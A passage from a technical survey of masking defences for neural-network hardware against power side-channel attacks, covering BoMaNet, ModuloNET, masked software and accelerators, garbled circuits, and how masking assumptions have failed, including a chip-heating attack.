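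BoMaNet has only one adder, which takes 100 cycles per addition, but it keeps the adder busy by interleaving additions for different neurons. Each addition for a neuron depends on the result of the previous one, and storing that result takes one more cycle. Processed alone, a neuron with 784 inputs would therefore take 784 × 101 = 79,184 cycles instead of 784. However, the adder is pipelined, so it can start a new addition every cycle as long as that addition doesn't depend on one still in progress. Neurons in the same layer don't depend on one another, so the hardware adds the first pixel for neuron 1, then for neuron 2, and so on up to neuron 101. By then, the partial sum of neuron 1 is ready for the second pixel. The hidden layers have 1,010 neurons because that is a multiple of 101.

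Only the output layer can't fill the pipeline, because it has ten neurons for 101 slots. Each of its 1,010 inputs therefore takes 101 cycles instead of ten, which adds about 92,000 cycles, or 3.2%, to a total of 2.84 million. This accounts for nearly all of the reported 3.5% increase in latency.

Keeping the slow masked adder busy saves time but increases area, because the chip has to store 101 unfinished sums and route each one to the adder at the right moment. This storage accounts for 66% of the additional lookup tables and 62% of the additional flip-flops. The masked adder accounts for only 12% and 16%, although it grew from 10 lookup tables to 954, and the random number generators account for 14% and 20%. In total, BoMaNet has 5.9 times the area of its unprotected counterpart.

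The 3.5% overhead is also relative to a slow baseline. Even without masking, BoMaNet's single adder needs about 900 times as many cycles per image as MaskedNet's adder tree, while using about a thirteenth of the area. At 24 MHz, a masked inference takes 122 milliseconds on BoMaNet and 0.3 milliseconds on MaskedNet. BoMaNet's result therefore doesn't show that masking would add as little latency to a design built for speed.

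The team tested BoMaNet on a smaller FPGA, a Spartan-6, using the leakage t-test. With the random numbers off, the score exceeded 4.5 throughout the run. With them on, two million traces showed no first-order leakage except during the input layer. The hardware loads unmasked pixels from memory in that layer, so its power draw differs between a fixed image and random ones. The pixels are not secret, so Dubey and colleagues argued that this leakage was harmless. But it would also hide any leakage from the weights, so the t-test could not show whether the weights leak in the input layer, where an attacker who knows the inputs has to begin.

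In the leakage tests, each trace contained 15 million measurements. Capturing two million traces took a week and filled 28 terabytes, and computing one t-test took three days. A second-order test on the whole design with a million traces found no leakage, although a design with two shares must have second-order leakage. To check that their equipment could detect it, the team placed 32 copies of the masked AND gate side by side with the same inputs and slowed the clock to 1.5 MHz. Second-order leakage then appeared within 500,000 traces, with no first-order leakage.

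### A faster adder and a cheaper gate

Most of BoMaNet's area is used to store sums in progress, so an adder with a shorter delay should reduce it. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues, 2021) replaced the original adder, which passes the carry from one bit to the next, with a Kogge-Stone adder. The Kogge-Stone adder computes whether each bit position would create a carry or pass one on, then combines these results across neighbouring groups of bits until every carry is known. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of bits. The delay of the masked 20-bit adder fell from 100 cycles to 31, so the hardware only has to store 32 sums.

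The storage shrank from 5,486 lookup tables to 1,792. The adder grew by about 640 lookup tables because it has more AND gates, and the random number generators grew by about 1,900 to supply the extra random bits it needs, leaving a net saving of about 1,100. The paper reports that the area-delay overhead, the product of area and latency, fell from 5.4 to 4.7 times. These figures are the ratios for lookup tables alone, which the team counted because the chip runs out of them first. The latency stayed at 2.94 million cycles, and with flip-flops included, the area overhead fell only from 5.9 to about 5.5 times.

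Dubey and colleagues also tried putting each masked AND gate into a single five-input lookup table, without the flip-flops between the gate's steps. The whole design then used 2.7 times fewer lookup tables and three times fewer flip-flops. But glitches can occur inside a lookup table, and first-order leakage appeared after about 270,000 traces.

They argued that this gate might still be good enough, because an attacker can also extract the weights of a similar network mathematically from its answers to a few million chosen inputs. Protecting against power analysis that needs more traces than that gains little. This is a sensible way to set a target for a network, though it wouldn't work for a cipher, whose key should survive any feasible number of queries. However, the gate falls short of this target by a factor of about ten in the low-noise setup, unless recovering a weight from the leak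 takes many more traces than detecting the leak.

In the same paper, the team combined the masked design with shuffling, at a cost of 16 lookup tables.

### ModuloNET

BoMaNet's adder uses a lot of resources because Boolean masking is poorly suited to addition. Arithmetic masking works well for addition but requires numbers that wrap around, so ModuloNET, published in late 2021 for a 2022 journal issue, changes the network to compute all sums modulo K = 2¹⁵ = 32,768. A 15-bit register does this by dropping the final carry. Each pixel gets a 15-bit random number, so both shares are uniform over the whole range and there is no separate sign bit to leak.

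A network that works modulo K has no negative numbers, so Dubey and colleagues had to change three of its parts. One is the activation function, which now treats every sum from K/2 upwards as negative, as in two's complement. Its output is therefore again the inverted top bit of the sum.

Batch normalization was harder. This step rescales each neuron's sums so that their average and spread stay steady during training. For a sum y with average μ and variance σ², it computes

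g(y) = γ(y − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

where γ and β are learned and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. After training, all of these are fixed, so the formula reduces to g(y) = ψy + φ for two constants ψ and φ. These are fractions, which don't fit into integer arithmetic modulo K. But the activation function only uses the sign of the result. If ψ is positive, then ψy + φ ≥ 0 exactly when y + φ/ψ ≥ 0. The designer can therefore round φ/ψ to a whole number, add it to the neuron's bias in advance and drop batch normalization from the hardware. With ψ = 0.02 and φ = −0.5, for instance, the bias goes down by 25. To make sure that ψ is positive, the team prevented γ from becoming negative during training.

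In the output layer, the network picks the class with the highest score, but scores are stored modulo K, so a slightly negative score becomes a very large number. With K = 32,768, a score of −5 is stored as 32,763, and a plain comparison would pick it over a score of 120. ModuloNET first searches for the largest stored number below K/2. If there isn't one, all the scores are negative, and it picks the largest stored number, which represents the score closest to zero.

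These changes preserve the network's answers as long as no sum leaves the range from −16,384 to 16,383. Sums in the first layer could exceed this range, because the pixels run from −128 to 127 and a sum of 784 of them could reach about 100,000. With real images the terms largely cancel, and a modulus of 2¹⁵ was enough to reach the lowest error rate on MNIST. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that a modulus chosen on the training data suits new data only if they resemble the training data.

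The modular network lost little accuracy. On MNIST, it reached 98.77%, compared with 99.04% for an ordinary binarized network. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional version reached 87.83% instead of 88.60%, and on CIFAR-100 the loss was also below one percentage point. The team measured these figures in software, on larger networks than the ones they built in hardware. The MNIST network had layers of 4,096 neurons, four times the size of those on the FPGA.

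The hardware runs two ordinary 15-bit adders in parallel, one for each share. The second adder uses 5 to 10 lookup tables, whereas the team put a 15-bit adder in BoMaNet's style at 716. Each addition also finishes in one cycle, so ModuloNET doesn't have to keep a hundred neurons in progress. It still needs masked AND gates to find the top bit of the sum and to compare the scores, and it uses Groß's domain-oriented gadget for these. The activation is in one-bit Boolean shares, but the next layer needs 15-bit arithmetic shares. The hardware therefore pads both Boolean shares with the same 14 random bits, which cancel under XOR, before it converts them.

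ModuloNET uses 43% fewer lookup tables and 34% fewer flip-flops than BoMaNet, but it needs 96 random bits per cycle, compared with BoMaNet's 73. Masking adds only 840 cycles to an inference of 2.9 million. The table gives each design's resource use before and after masking.

| Design | FPGA | Hidden layers | Cycles per image | Lookup tables | Flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaskedNet | Kintex-7 | 3 × 1,024 | 3,192 → 7,248 | 20,296 → 55,508 | 18,733 → 33,290 |
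| BoMaNet | Spartan-6 | 3 × 1,010 | 2.85 → 2.94 million | 1,833 → 9,833 | 1,125 → 7,624 |
| BoMaNet with Kogge-Stone adder | Spartan-6 | 3 × 1,023 | 2.85 → 2.94 million | 1,833 → 8,724 | 1,125 → 7,483 |
| ModuloNET | Spartan-6 | 3 × 1,024 | 2.913 → 2.914 million | 1,833 → 5,635 | 1,125 → 5,009 |

The team also built a small network with one convolutional layer. Its masked version used just under 1.9 times as many lookup tables as the unprotected one, a lower ratio than for the digit reader. The masked parts of the two networks are mostly the same, but the convolutional network needs more control logic to step through the image. This logic doesn't depend on the weights, so it needs no masking, and it lowers the ratio by making the unprotected design bigger.

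ModuloNET gives proofs as well as measurements. Its model assumes that a probe on a wire also picks up every signal feeding into it from the last register onward, because a glitch could combine any of them. The paper proves the weighted sum, the activation function and the output comparison secure at first order against such a probe. For the conversions between the two kinds of shares, it proves only that no single wire reveals the secret when there are no glitches. The proofs assume that the attacker can't probe the circuit that creates the shares.

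The team ran the clock at 1.5 MHz to get a cleaner signal. At that speed a full inference takes 1.9 seconds, so two million would have taken at least 44 days. To shorten the test, the team cut the hidden layers to 64 neurons, arguing that the hardware repeats the same steps for every neuron, however many there are. With a million traces for a fixed image and a million for random ones, the t-test showed no first-order leakage. This time they checked the input layer properly, using a separate version of the design that masks all the pixels before the computation starts. Ten million traces of a short, randomly chosen part of the run showed no leakage either. However, Mehta and colleagues later produced first-order leakage in ModuloNET by heating the chip.

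### What binarization makes easy and what it excludes

Single-bit weights and activations do much to keep the overhead of these designs low. The hardware never multiplies two shared numbers in a weighted sum, and it doesn't need a multiplier even for an unshared weight. Max pooling over single bits is an OR operation, which one masked AND gate and some inverters can compute. The neuron outputs only the sign of its sum, so the hardware can discard the scale factor in batch normalization.

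Most networks use wider numbers, which rule out several of these shortcuts. ReLU passes on the size of a positive sum as well as its sign, so the hardware has to multiply the shared sign by the shared sum, as in the masked ReLU of Athanasiou and colleagues. The scale factor in batch normalization also affects the output, so it can't be absorbed into the bias. The sums get wider too, which makes every masked carry chain and share conversion larger. Adding up 784 8-bit pixels takes at most 19 bits with weights of ±1, but about 26 bits with 8-bit weights. Floating-point numbers don't wrap around, so ModuloNET's approach doesn't apply to them directly.

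Network size is another limit, because all three designs store every weight on the chip, which keeps an attacker from watching traffic to external memory. Dubey and colleagues found that on-chip memory, not the masked logic, became the bottleneck as they enlarged ModuloNET. Binarization helps by shrinking a 32-bit weight to one bit, but the FPGA they used was already too small for their full convolutional network.

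Later work on binarized networks has stayed at a similar scale. *ARMOR* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces new first-order masked gadgets for the activation function and for choosing the winning class, the two steps that arithmetic masking alone can't handle. Its code tests them on a digit-recognition network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons.

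## Masking for wider arithmetic, software and processors

With weights of 8 or more bits, a masked network has to perform actual multiplications, and a product can have as many bits as its two factors combined. The device has to shorten the results before the next layer, while they are still split into shares. Designs published between 2022 and 2024 do this in software, on an FPGA and in a custom chip. Another design, a processor with masked instructions, has so far run only binarized networks.

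### Truncating a number that is in shares

Networks usually use floating-point numbers. Athanasiou and colleagues used fixed-point numbers instead, because splitting floating-point numbers into shares loses too much precision. A fixed-point number is an integer with an agreed number of fractional bits. With six fractional bits, the device stores 1.5 as 1.5 × 64 = 96 and 2.25 as 144. The product, 13,824, has twelve fractional bits, so the device shifts it right by six bits and gets 216, which represents 3.375. Without this truncation, the numbers would gain fractional bits at every layer until they overflowed.

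Truncating each share separately usually works, but it fails when the shares wrap around. If the device holds x as the shares x + r and −r, it can drop the last bits of x + r and of r, then subtract the second result from the first. For x = 20 with a modulus of 256, dropping two bits should give 5. With r = 101, x + r is 121, which truncates to 30, and r truncates to 25, so the difference is 5. With r = 250, however, x + r wraps from 270 to 14, which truncates to 3, while r truncates to 62, so the difference is −59. The sum wraps for 20 of the 256 possible values of r. Without a wrap, the result is off by at most one in the last place.

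Large truncation errors are rare when the modulus is much larger than the values. Athanasiou and colleagues used 32-bit words and limited the values to about 16 bits, which keeps the chance of a large error below 1 in 32,768 per truncation. (Their text gives a 99.99% chance of a wrong result, but according to the theorem they rely on, that is the chance of a correct one.) A layer of 1,000 neurons truncates 1,000 times, so at most about 3% of images would have a neuron with a large error. On MNIST, the masked networks' accuracy ranged from 0.33 percentage points below to 0.19 above that of their unmasked fixed-point versions.

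### Masked software and the price of random numbers

Athanasiou and colleagues released their gadgets as a C library for fully connected and convolutional networks. The library splits both weights and inputs into shares, so a fully connected layer with n inputs and m neurons takes about 4mn multiplications instead of mn. By their count, a masked ReLU takes 36 multiplications and 130 bitwise operations, because it converts its input to Boolean shares one bit at a time. But each neuron needs only one ReLU, so the weighted sums still account for most of the computation in a wide layer.

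They timed the library on a desktop processor, first with constants in place of the random numbers and then with actual random numbers. The table gives the processor cycles per MNIST image, in millions.

| Network | Unmasked | Masked with constants | Masked with fresh random numbers | Masked with reused random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 7.0 | 37.9 | 223.3 | 38.6 |
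| Two hidden layers of 128 neurons | 1.1 | 5.7 | 33.6 | 5.8 |
| Smaller convolutional network | 6.2 | 21.0 | 50.2 | 21.2 |
| Larger convolutional network | 58.8 | 137.9 | 238.6 | 138.3 |

Generating random numbers takes most of the time in the fully connected networks. The device gives every weight a new mask at each inference, so a layer with 784 inputs and 1,000 neurons needs 784,000 random numbers for its weights and another 9,000 for its biases and gadgets. Each 32-bit number takes about 230 cycles to generate. The relative overhead is smaller in convolutional networks because they have fewer weights for the amount of computation they do.

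Athanasiou and colleagues then reduced the random numbers needed to nine per layer. One masks all the parameters, three are used for the weighted sums and five for the ReLUs. Neurons in the same layer don't use one another's results, so they can all use the same nine. Max pooling is an exception because each comparison takes the previous maximum as an input, so reusing a random number from one comparison to the next would cancel the masks. With this change, masking made the tested networks about 2.4 to 5.6 times slower.

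Reusing the mask is proven safe against an attacker who reads only one intermediate value, but it helps an attacker who can combine several. If all the weights in a layer share a mask, subtracting one masked weight from another gives the true difference between them. The mask also appears many times within a single trace, so an attacker can average out some of the noise when estimating it.

The security proofs work by simulating each intermediate value in a gadget, which means showing that someone with at most one share of each input could generate numbers with exactly the same distribution. The value therefore reveals no more about an input than one of its random shares would. Strong non-interference also requires that any single output share can be simulated without any input shares.

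A plain masked addition fails this stricter requirement. It computes z₀ = x₀ + y₀ for the first shares and z₁ = x₁ + y₁ for the second. Simulating z₀ requires x₀, so if a later gadget combines z₀ with x₁, its result depends on both shares of x and the proof no longer holds. Subtracting a fresh random number from x₀ and adding it to x₁ before the addition prevents this. The truncation gadget ends with a similar step.

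The team measured an ARM Cortex-M4 microcontroller running at 168 MHz, on a board that bypasses the voltage regulator to give a cleaner signal. The test network had two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, which kept the traces short. With the random numbers switched off, a t-test clearly detected leakage at 100,000 traces. With them on, it detected no first-order leakage in a million traces, whether or not the network reused random numbers. A second-order test found leakage, as expected with two shares.

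A PC generated the shares and random numbers and sent them to the board, so the test did not cover an on-chip random number generator. The team treated processor-specific leakage, such as one share overwriting another in a register, as a separate problem.

The library's activation functions are ReLU and max pooling, both of which compare numbers and select one. Transformers, the networks behind language models, also use softmax and often GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. These functions involve exponentials, and softmax also involves division, so masking them requires further gadgets or approximations that work on shares.

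### A fixed-point accelerator

A dedicated circuit can speed up masked arithmetic, but it must also handle glitches. In 2023, Brosch, Probst, Glaser and Sigl built a masked FPGA accelerator for feedforward networks with fixed-point numbers. They modified an existing arithmetic masking scheme to prevent incorrect results, and showed that the individual modules are secure in the presence of glitches under the same probe model as ModuloNET.

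The accelerator showed no leakage in a t-test with two million measurements. It ran up to 38 times faster than masked software and had about 4.1 times the throughput of other masked hardware accelerators. Both comparisons are with protected designs, so they show the benefit of dedicated hardware but not the overhead of adding masking to an unprotected accelerator.

### Threshold implementations on a custom chip

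Maji (2022), in *Attacking & Defending Embedded Neural Network Implementations against Power Side-Channel Attacks*, presents a chip that deals with glitches through threshold implementations. These split every bit into three Boolean shares, and the circuit for each output share leaves out one share of every input. In its basic form, the product p = ab becomes

p₁ = a₂b₂ ⊕ a₂b₃ ⊕ a₃b₂
p₂ = a₃b₃ ⊕ a₃b₁ ⊕ a₁b₃
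p₃ = a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁

These nine terms make up the full product of a and b. The circuit for p₁ receives neither a₁ nor b₁, so a glitch there can mix at most two of the three shares of each input, and two shares reveal nothing about a or b. Groß's two-share gadget instead uses registers to keep the signals apart.

The output shares of the basic form are not uniformly random. When a and b are both 0, 7 of the 16 equally likely ways to share them give 0 for all three output shares, whereas uniform sharing would give 4. A circuit that feeds such shares into further multiplications can leak, so the designer has to add fresh random bits.

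Masking a full multiply-accumulate circuit in this way would have increased energy use 37.9 times, according to the survey *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (2025). Maji's chip avoids most of this increase by limiting weights to powers of two. Multiplying by 8, for example, only shifts a binary number three places to the left, and the hardware can shift each share separately. The survey reports a negligible loss of accuracy in detecting irregular heartbeats and epileptic seizures, but the evidence does not cover tasks that need finer weights. These medical uses fit the chip's intended setting, for which Zewe (2022) gives the example of a smartwatch monitoring a patient after a heart attack.

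The chip still has to add up the shifted numbers, and additions produce carries. The accumulator avoids combining shares that are not jointly uniform where it can, and adds fresh random bits where it can't. These bits come from Trivium, a lightweight cipher that turns a key into a long stream of random-looking bits. The Trivium circuit is itself a threshold implementation, which makes it harder to learn the masks by measuring it. The chip also stores the weights encrypted and decrypts them in a protected unit.

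Protection multiplies the energy per MAC by 5.5, from 2.1 to 11.5 picojoules, and the latency by 1.4. It also increases the area by 64%. *A Threshold Implementation-Based Neural Network Accelerator With Power And Electromagnetic Side-Channel Countermeasures*, the journal paper on the design, reports a chip size of 0.159 mm² in a 28-nanometre process. The unprotected MAC circuit failed the t-test after about 1,200 traces, while the protected one passed with two million.

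Maji compares these overheads with those of earlier designs, but the 64% includes the chip's memory, whereas the area overheads of the FPGA designs count only lookup tables and flip-flops. The comparison also gives BoMaNet a latency overhead of 101 times, calculated for 50 MACs, but interleaving hides nearly all of this delay in a complete inference.

### Masked instructions for a processor

Dedicated accelerators are fast, but many support only one network. In *Hardware-Software Co-design for Side-Channel Protected Neural Network Inference* (2023), Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues attached a masked coprocessor to a small processor based on RISC-V, an open instruction set, and added five instructions to control the coprocessor. One sets the location of the weights and other data, one fetches the input, and the other three start an input, hidden or output layer. Programmers call these instructions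 through a C library, choosing the number and size of the layers and whether to mask each one.

The coprocessor has two accumulators. In a masked layer, each adds up one arithmetic share. In an unmasked layer, one takes the even-numbered products and the other the odd-numbered ones, which halves the time, and the hardware then adds the two totals. That addition would reveal the secret sum in a masked layer, so the designers send zeros down this path whenever masking is on, and use registers to stop a late control signal from briefly letting the shares through.

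Switching masking off makes sense for layers whose weights are public, such as the early layers of a published network when a company has retrained only the last ones. It is riskier for layers with secret weights. An attacker who works through the network in order may get stuck at a masked first layer, but a later unmasked layer processes its activations in the clear. If the attacker can read these from the power draw, they no longer need the earlier weights to attack that layer.

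The system uses 4,797 lookup tables and 3,981 flip-flops on a Spartan-6 FPGA. For a binarized network with 64 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and ten outputs, masking raises the cycle count from 4,997 to 10,150. Dubey and colleagues estimate 467,000 cycles for a network with 784 inputs and 512 hidden neurons, compared with 19.7 million for the software of Athanasiou and colleagues. They describe the software as running on a microcontroller, but the 19.7 million cycles come from the desktop processor. At 3.4 GHz, the desktop processor takes about 6 milliseconds, whereas the coprocessor would take about 47 milliseconds at the 10 MHz used in the tests.

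On the FPGA, CPA revealed weights of the unmasked network after about 6,000 traces but failed against the masked network with a million. The t-test used a million traces for a fixed input and a million for random inputs. With every layer masked, it showed leakage only while the hardware loaded unmasked pixels in the input layer, and a version that prepared the shares in advance confirmed that this loading was the cause. When the team switched off masking in the second hidden layer or the output layer, further leakage appeared only in that layer.

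All these measurements are for binarized networks. Dubey and colleagues also describe an extension to 8-bit weights but give no measurements for it. The extension multiplies each arithmetic share of an input by the unshared weight and converts the sum to Boolean shares. For ReLU, it then uses masked AND gates to combine the inverted sign bit with every other bit, so a negative sum becomes zero. This avoids the multiplication and the conversion back to arithmetic shares that Athanasiou and colleagues' ReLU uses, but the next layer still needs arithmetic shares. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* warns that constant conversion between the two kinds of shares may add prohibitive overhead in large networks with many layers.

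Dubey and Aysu report that they went on to prepare the design for fabrication as a chip in a 130-nanometre process.

### Garbled circuits instead of shares

HWGN2, an FPGA accelerator that Hashemi and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses garbled circuits instead of masking. Garbled circuits are a technique from secure two-party computation, in which two parties compute a result without revealing their inputs to each other. In the neural-network example in *Comparison of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuit Techniques* (2025), a server holds the weights and a client holds the input. The server scales the weights to integers and describes the whole network, including ReLU, as a circuit of logic gates.

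*XONN* (2019) describes how a garbled circuit works. For every wire, the server draws two random labels, one for 0 and one for 1. For each gate, it makes a table with four rows, one for each combination of input bits. Each row contains the label of the correct output bit, encrypted with the two matching input labels. The client receives the tables and one label for each input wire. It gets the labels for its own input bits through oblivious transfer, a protocol that lets it choose one of two labels without revealing its choice to the server. With one label for each input of a gate, the client can decrypt only one row, which gives it a label to use in the next gate. It repeats this until it reaches the output, without learning whether any label inside the network stands for 0 or 1.

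Garbling also blocks CPA on the client's device. The server has to draw new labels for every inference, so, as with masking, an attacker can't predict the strings in the registers. Unlike a masked device, which holds all the shares of a value, the client's device never holds enough information to recover the weights from its labels. The circuit's layout remains visible and can reveal the network's architecture. To hide the architecture too, the server can garble a general-purpose processor and supply the network as its program.

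Garbling requires a second party and a lot of data. The server handles the weights in the clear while garbling, so it must be out of the attacker's reach, and it has to supply new tables for every inference. An 8-bit MAC needs roughly 150 AND gates. With 128-bit labels, the four-row table for each AND gate takes 64 bytes, so each MAC needs almost 10 kilobytes, even if XOR gates need no tables, as in common optimized versions. A network with 784 inputs, 512 hidden neurons and ten outputs has about 407,000 MACs, so it would need around 4 gigabytes of tables per image. Better encodings of the AND gates can halve this, and binary weights reduce it much further because they replace multiplications with XNOR gates.

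For a network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, Athanasiou and colleagues cite times of 4.88 and 0.043 seconds, excluding communication, for two earlier secure multi-party computation systems. Their masked software took under 0.002 seconds. The timings come from different systems and do not include HWGN2, but masking appears to be much faster when the device must work alone and the attacker can only measure it. Garbled circuits make more sense when the attacker might read the device's memory and a trusted server can take part in every inference.

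## The assumptions behind masking and how they have failed

A proof or a clean leakage test for a masked design is only as good as the designer's assumptions about the chip. The argument for masking depends on five of them:

- The shares are uniformly random, and the device draws new ones for every inference.
- No wire, register or memory cell depends on all the shares of a secret, even for an instant.
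- The power drawn by one share does not depend on the others.
- The measurements are noisy enough.
- The attacker combines no more points of a trace than the order of the masking allows.

An attacker can combine more points, so in practice masking relies on noise to make this difficult. All five assumptions have failed in at least one case, some on masked neural networks and others only in cryptography.

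### Biased or leaking masks

A small bias in the random numbers makes first-order attacks possible again. If a mask bit r is 1 with a probability of 55% instead of 50%, the share x ⊕ r averages 0.55 when x is 0 and 0.45 when x is 1. This gap is a tenth of what it would be without masking, so a first-order attack needs about a hundred times as many traces as on an unmasked device. That factor stays the same however noisy the device is, whereas with uniform masks the attacker's extra work would grow with the noise.

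Uniform masks have the same problem if the trace leaks information about them. An attacker who guesses the mask bit correctly 55% of the time can keep only the traces where the guess was 1, in which the mask is biased. In *Exploiting Small Leakages in Masks*, DeTrano, Guilley and colleagues used small leaks of this kind to turn a second-order attack on the cipher AES into a first-order one.

MaskedNet broke the uniformity assumption with its signed shares, and ModuloNET restored it by making every sum wrap around. The random number generator also needs protection. In their rebuilt version of ModuloNET, Mehta and colleagues created the shares with a linear-feedback shift register, a row of flip-flops that computes each new bit as the XOR of some of the current ones. The register needs little hardware and produces well-balanced bits, but anyone who learns a short run of its output can calculate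 the rest. Maji's chip generates its random numbers with a masked cipher circuit instead.

### Shares that meet on a wire or in a register

In the original probing model, a probe reads one settled value. *Composable Masking Schemes in the Presence of Physical Defaults* (Faust, Grosso and colleagues, 2018) introduced the robust probing model, which has stronger, glitch-extended probes. Such a probe reads every signal that feeds into a wire, back to the last register. If those signals together reveal the secret, the circuit fails, even if the settled value on the wire would be harmless. ModuloNET's proofs use these glitch-extended probes.

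Groß's multiplication gadget passes this test because of its registers. A glitch-extended probe on its first output reads only the stored values x₀y₀ and x₀y₁ ⊕ r, and r masks the second. Without the registers, the probe would also reach y₀ and y₁, which together reveal y.

This protection does not automatically carry over to higher orders. *Glitch-Resistant Masking Revisited* points out that domain-oriented masking and several similar schemes had no formal proof for arbitrary orders when they were introduced, and that it was unclear whether their gadgets could be safely chained. Later analysis found flaws in the higher-order versions. ModuloNET uses the gadget only at first order.

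In software, shares are more often combined through transitions. If a processor holds the Boolean shares 57 and 93 of the secret 100 and writes one over the other in a register, the bits that flip are the ones set in 57 ⊕ 93 = 100. The number of flips is therefore the Hamming weight of the secret, whatever the mask was. The leak is first-order even though the program never computes the secret.

*SoK*, a 2025 guide by Belaïd, Cassiers and colleagues to building provably secure masked software, recommends clearing the processor after each operation by running the same routine on constant or random data. Whether this works depends on the processor's internal design, so developers may have to try several versions. Belaïd and colleagues also developed a test of whether the clearing works, which checks if the power drawn during two successive operations is the sum of one part that depends on the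 first operation's data and another that depends on the second's.

### The flaw in ModuloNET's share conversion

For a 2024 study of heat, Mehta and colleagues rebuilt ModuloNET from its description because its code was not public. Before testing the effect of heat, they found with a t-test on 100,000 traces that their version leaked at room temperature.

To find the cause, they used VERICA, a program that takes a circuit's gate list with the shares labelled and checks mathematically whether any permitted probe would reveal a secret. The module that converts Boolean shares to arithmetic ones passed with ordinary probes but failed with glitch-extended ones, because a single glitch-extended probe inside the module could expose both Boolean shares of an activation.

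The leakage arose because ModuloNET stores a layer's activations in a memory block as one-bit shares and pads them with random bits only after reading them back. Mehta and colleagues changed the hardware to pad the shares before storing them, so each stored share takes 15 bits of memory instead of one. After this change, the t-test showed no leakage with two million traces.

ModuloNET proved this conversion secure only in the absence of glitches, so the proof did not cover this flaw. Its measurements showed no leakage, and Mehta and colleagues think the original hardware may have avoided the problem in a way the published description omits, but they couldn't check this without the code.

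### Shares that influence each other's power draw

Even if two shares are never combined in the logic, the circuits that process them use the same power supply. When one circuit draws current, the supply voltage dips slightly, which changes how much power the other draws.

A simple model shows why this matters. Let x₀ and x₁ be the two Boolean shares of a bit x, and let the measured power be

P = x₀ + x₁ + c·x₀x₁ + noise

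where c is the strength of the coupling. Without coupling, the average power is 1 whether x is 0 or 1. The product x₀x₁, however, averages ½ when x is 0, because the shares are then both 0 or both 1, and it is always 0 when x is 1. The average power therefore differs by c/2 between the two cases, and a first-order attack can detect this with enough traces. Simply adding up the shares' separate power draws is harmless, which is why masking works when a probe measures the whole chip at once.

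*Hardware Masking, Revisited* (De Cnudde, Ender and Moradi, 2018) reported that masked FPGA designs can leak unexpectedly even when implemented without mistakes. According to Mehta and colleagues, the study covered the number of shares, measurement resistor, supply voltage, circuit size, clock frequency and temperature. De Cnudde and colleagues heated their chips in a climate chamber and observed the effect of temperature between 50 and 70 °C.

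Temperature changes how fast the transistors switch, and so which parts of the two circuits draw current at the same moment. Heat lowers the voltage at which a transistor turns on by about 2 to 4 millivolts per degree, which speeds up switching, but it also makes charge carriers less mobile, which slows switching down. Mehta and colleagues found that warming the surroundings from 25 to 61.5 °C cut the delay of a flip-flop from 793 to 783 picoseconds and that of a chain of ten lookup tables from 85 to 77 picoseconds. At 73.6 °C, the delays rose to 807 and 109 picoseconds, longer than at room temperature. A design that passes its tests at room temperature may therefore have different timing when it is hot.

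### Heating a masked network with its own inputs

A climate chamber costs over $10,000, so Mehta and colleagues looked for a way to heat the chip from within. FPGA accelerators usually store their inputs in memory blocks on the chip, and a block draws the most power when many of its bits flip at once. An attacker who can choose the inputs can therefore heat the chip by sending images with alternating ones and zeros, which keep the bits flipping. The attacker doesn't need to change the design or know how it works.

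The chip reached a maximum of 42.1 °C with a normal image and 72.9 °C with flipping images, nearly stabilizing after about 20 minutes of flipping. The higher temperature is within the chip's normal operating range, so a sensor that guards against overheating would not have stopped the attack. A t-test with two million traces had detected no first-order leakage in the repaired design, but it did detect some with the same number of traces when the heating was on. The team monitored the random number generator and saw nothing unusual, so faulty masks are an unlikely explanation.

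They then attacked the weights using a Hamming distance model and Pearson correlation, as in CPA. The table gives the number of traces needed for the correlation to pass the 99.99% confidence threshold. The last row is from a further test in a climate chamber with the internal heating off.

| Masks | Heating | Attack | Hidden layer | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | None | First-order | 230,000 | 70,000 |
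| On | None | First-order | Failed with 1,000,000 | Failed with 500,000 |
| On | None | Second-order | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| On | Flipping inputs | First-order | 880,000 | About 200,000 |
| On | Climate chamber at 61.5 °C | First-order | 70,000 | 110,000 |

The heated chip clearly lost its first-order protection. But when the chip was heated with inputs, the first-order attack needed more traces on the hidden layer than a second-order attack without heat, and about as many on the output layer. The first-order attack is still simpler, because the attacker does not have to find and combine two points in the trace. With the chamber, the first-order attack needed fewer traces than the second-order attack. Mehta and colleagues suggest that the chamber may warm the chip more evenly.

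The individual trace counts are probably rough. On the hidden layer, two of the attacks on the masked design needed fewer traces than the attack with masking turned off, which is hard to explain if masking provides any protection.

The experiment was also limited in several ways. The network had only 100 inputs, 64 hidden neurons and ten outputs. A t-test needs controlled inputs, so the team could not flip the real input memory during the measurements and instead flipped 120 memory blocks they had added to the design. The test board had no temperature sensor, so the temperatures come from a second board with a similar chip. However, a simulation of the test board at room temperature gave a similar result for normal operation, 40.2 °C. The team compared the correct weight guess with only 14 wrong ones and did not extract a full set of weights.

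The design still leaked in the chamber, where the added blocks were idle, so the leakage did not depend on their electrical activity. A real accelerator's input memory has not yet been shown to heat the chip enough by itself to cause leakage. Mehta and colleagues argue that a full-size network would get hotter, because 784 pixels would need about 1,048 memory blocks. Their simulation of a larger FPGA with that many blocks gave 64.2 °C, lower than the 72.9 °C they measured but within the range where De Cnudde and colleagues saw leakage.

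The available repairs are partial. Mehta and colleagues had already turned off the design software's optimizations to keep the shares in separate places on the chip, but this did not prevent the leak. Storing inputs outside the chip would remove the source of heat but slow the accelerator down. Using memory more efficiently would keep the chip cooler, but nobody has tested whether that is enough for a masked design. Processing the shares one after another, as MaskedNet does, keeps them from drawing current at the same time, but one share may then overwrite the other.

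### Too little noise

A proof in the probing model does not include noise. The designer has to assume that an attacker with real traces would find it too hard to read more values than the model allows.

In *t-Probing (In-)Security*, Hesse, Feldtkeller and colleagues (2025) broke a masked cryptographic routine with a single trace, without first training on a device whose secrets they knew. The routine, which picks random polynomials for encryption schemes designed to withstand quantum computers, had tenth-order masking and a valid security proof. They found that the noise needed to make such a proof meaningful can be substantial and hard to achieve, and that shares that are not uniformly distributed can increase the amount needed.

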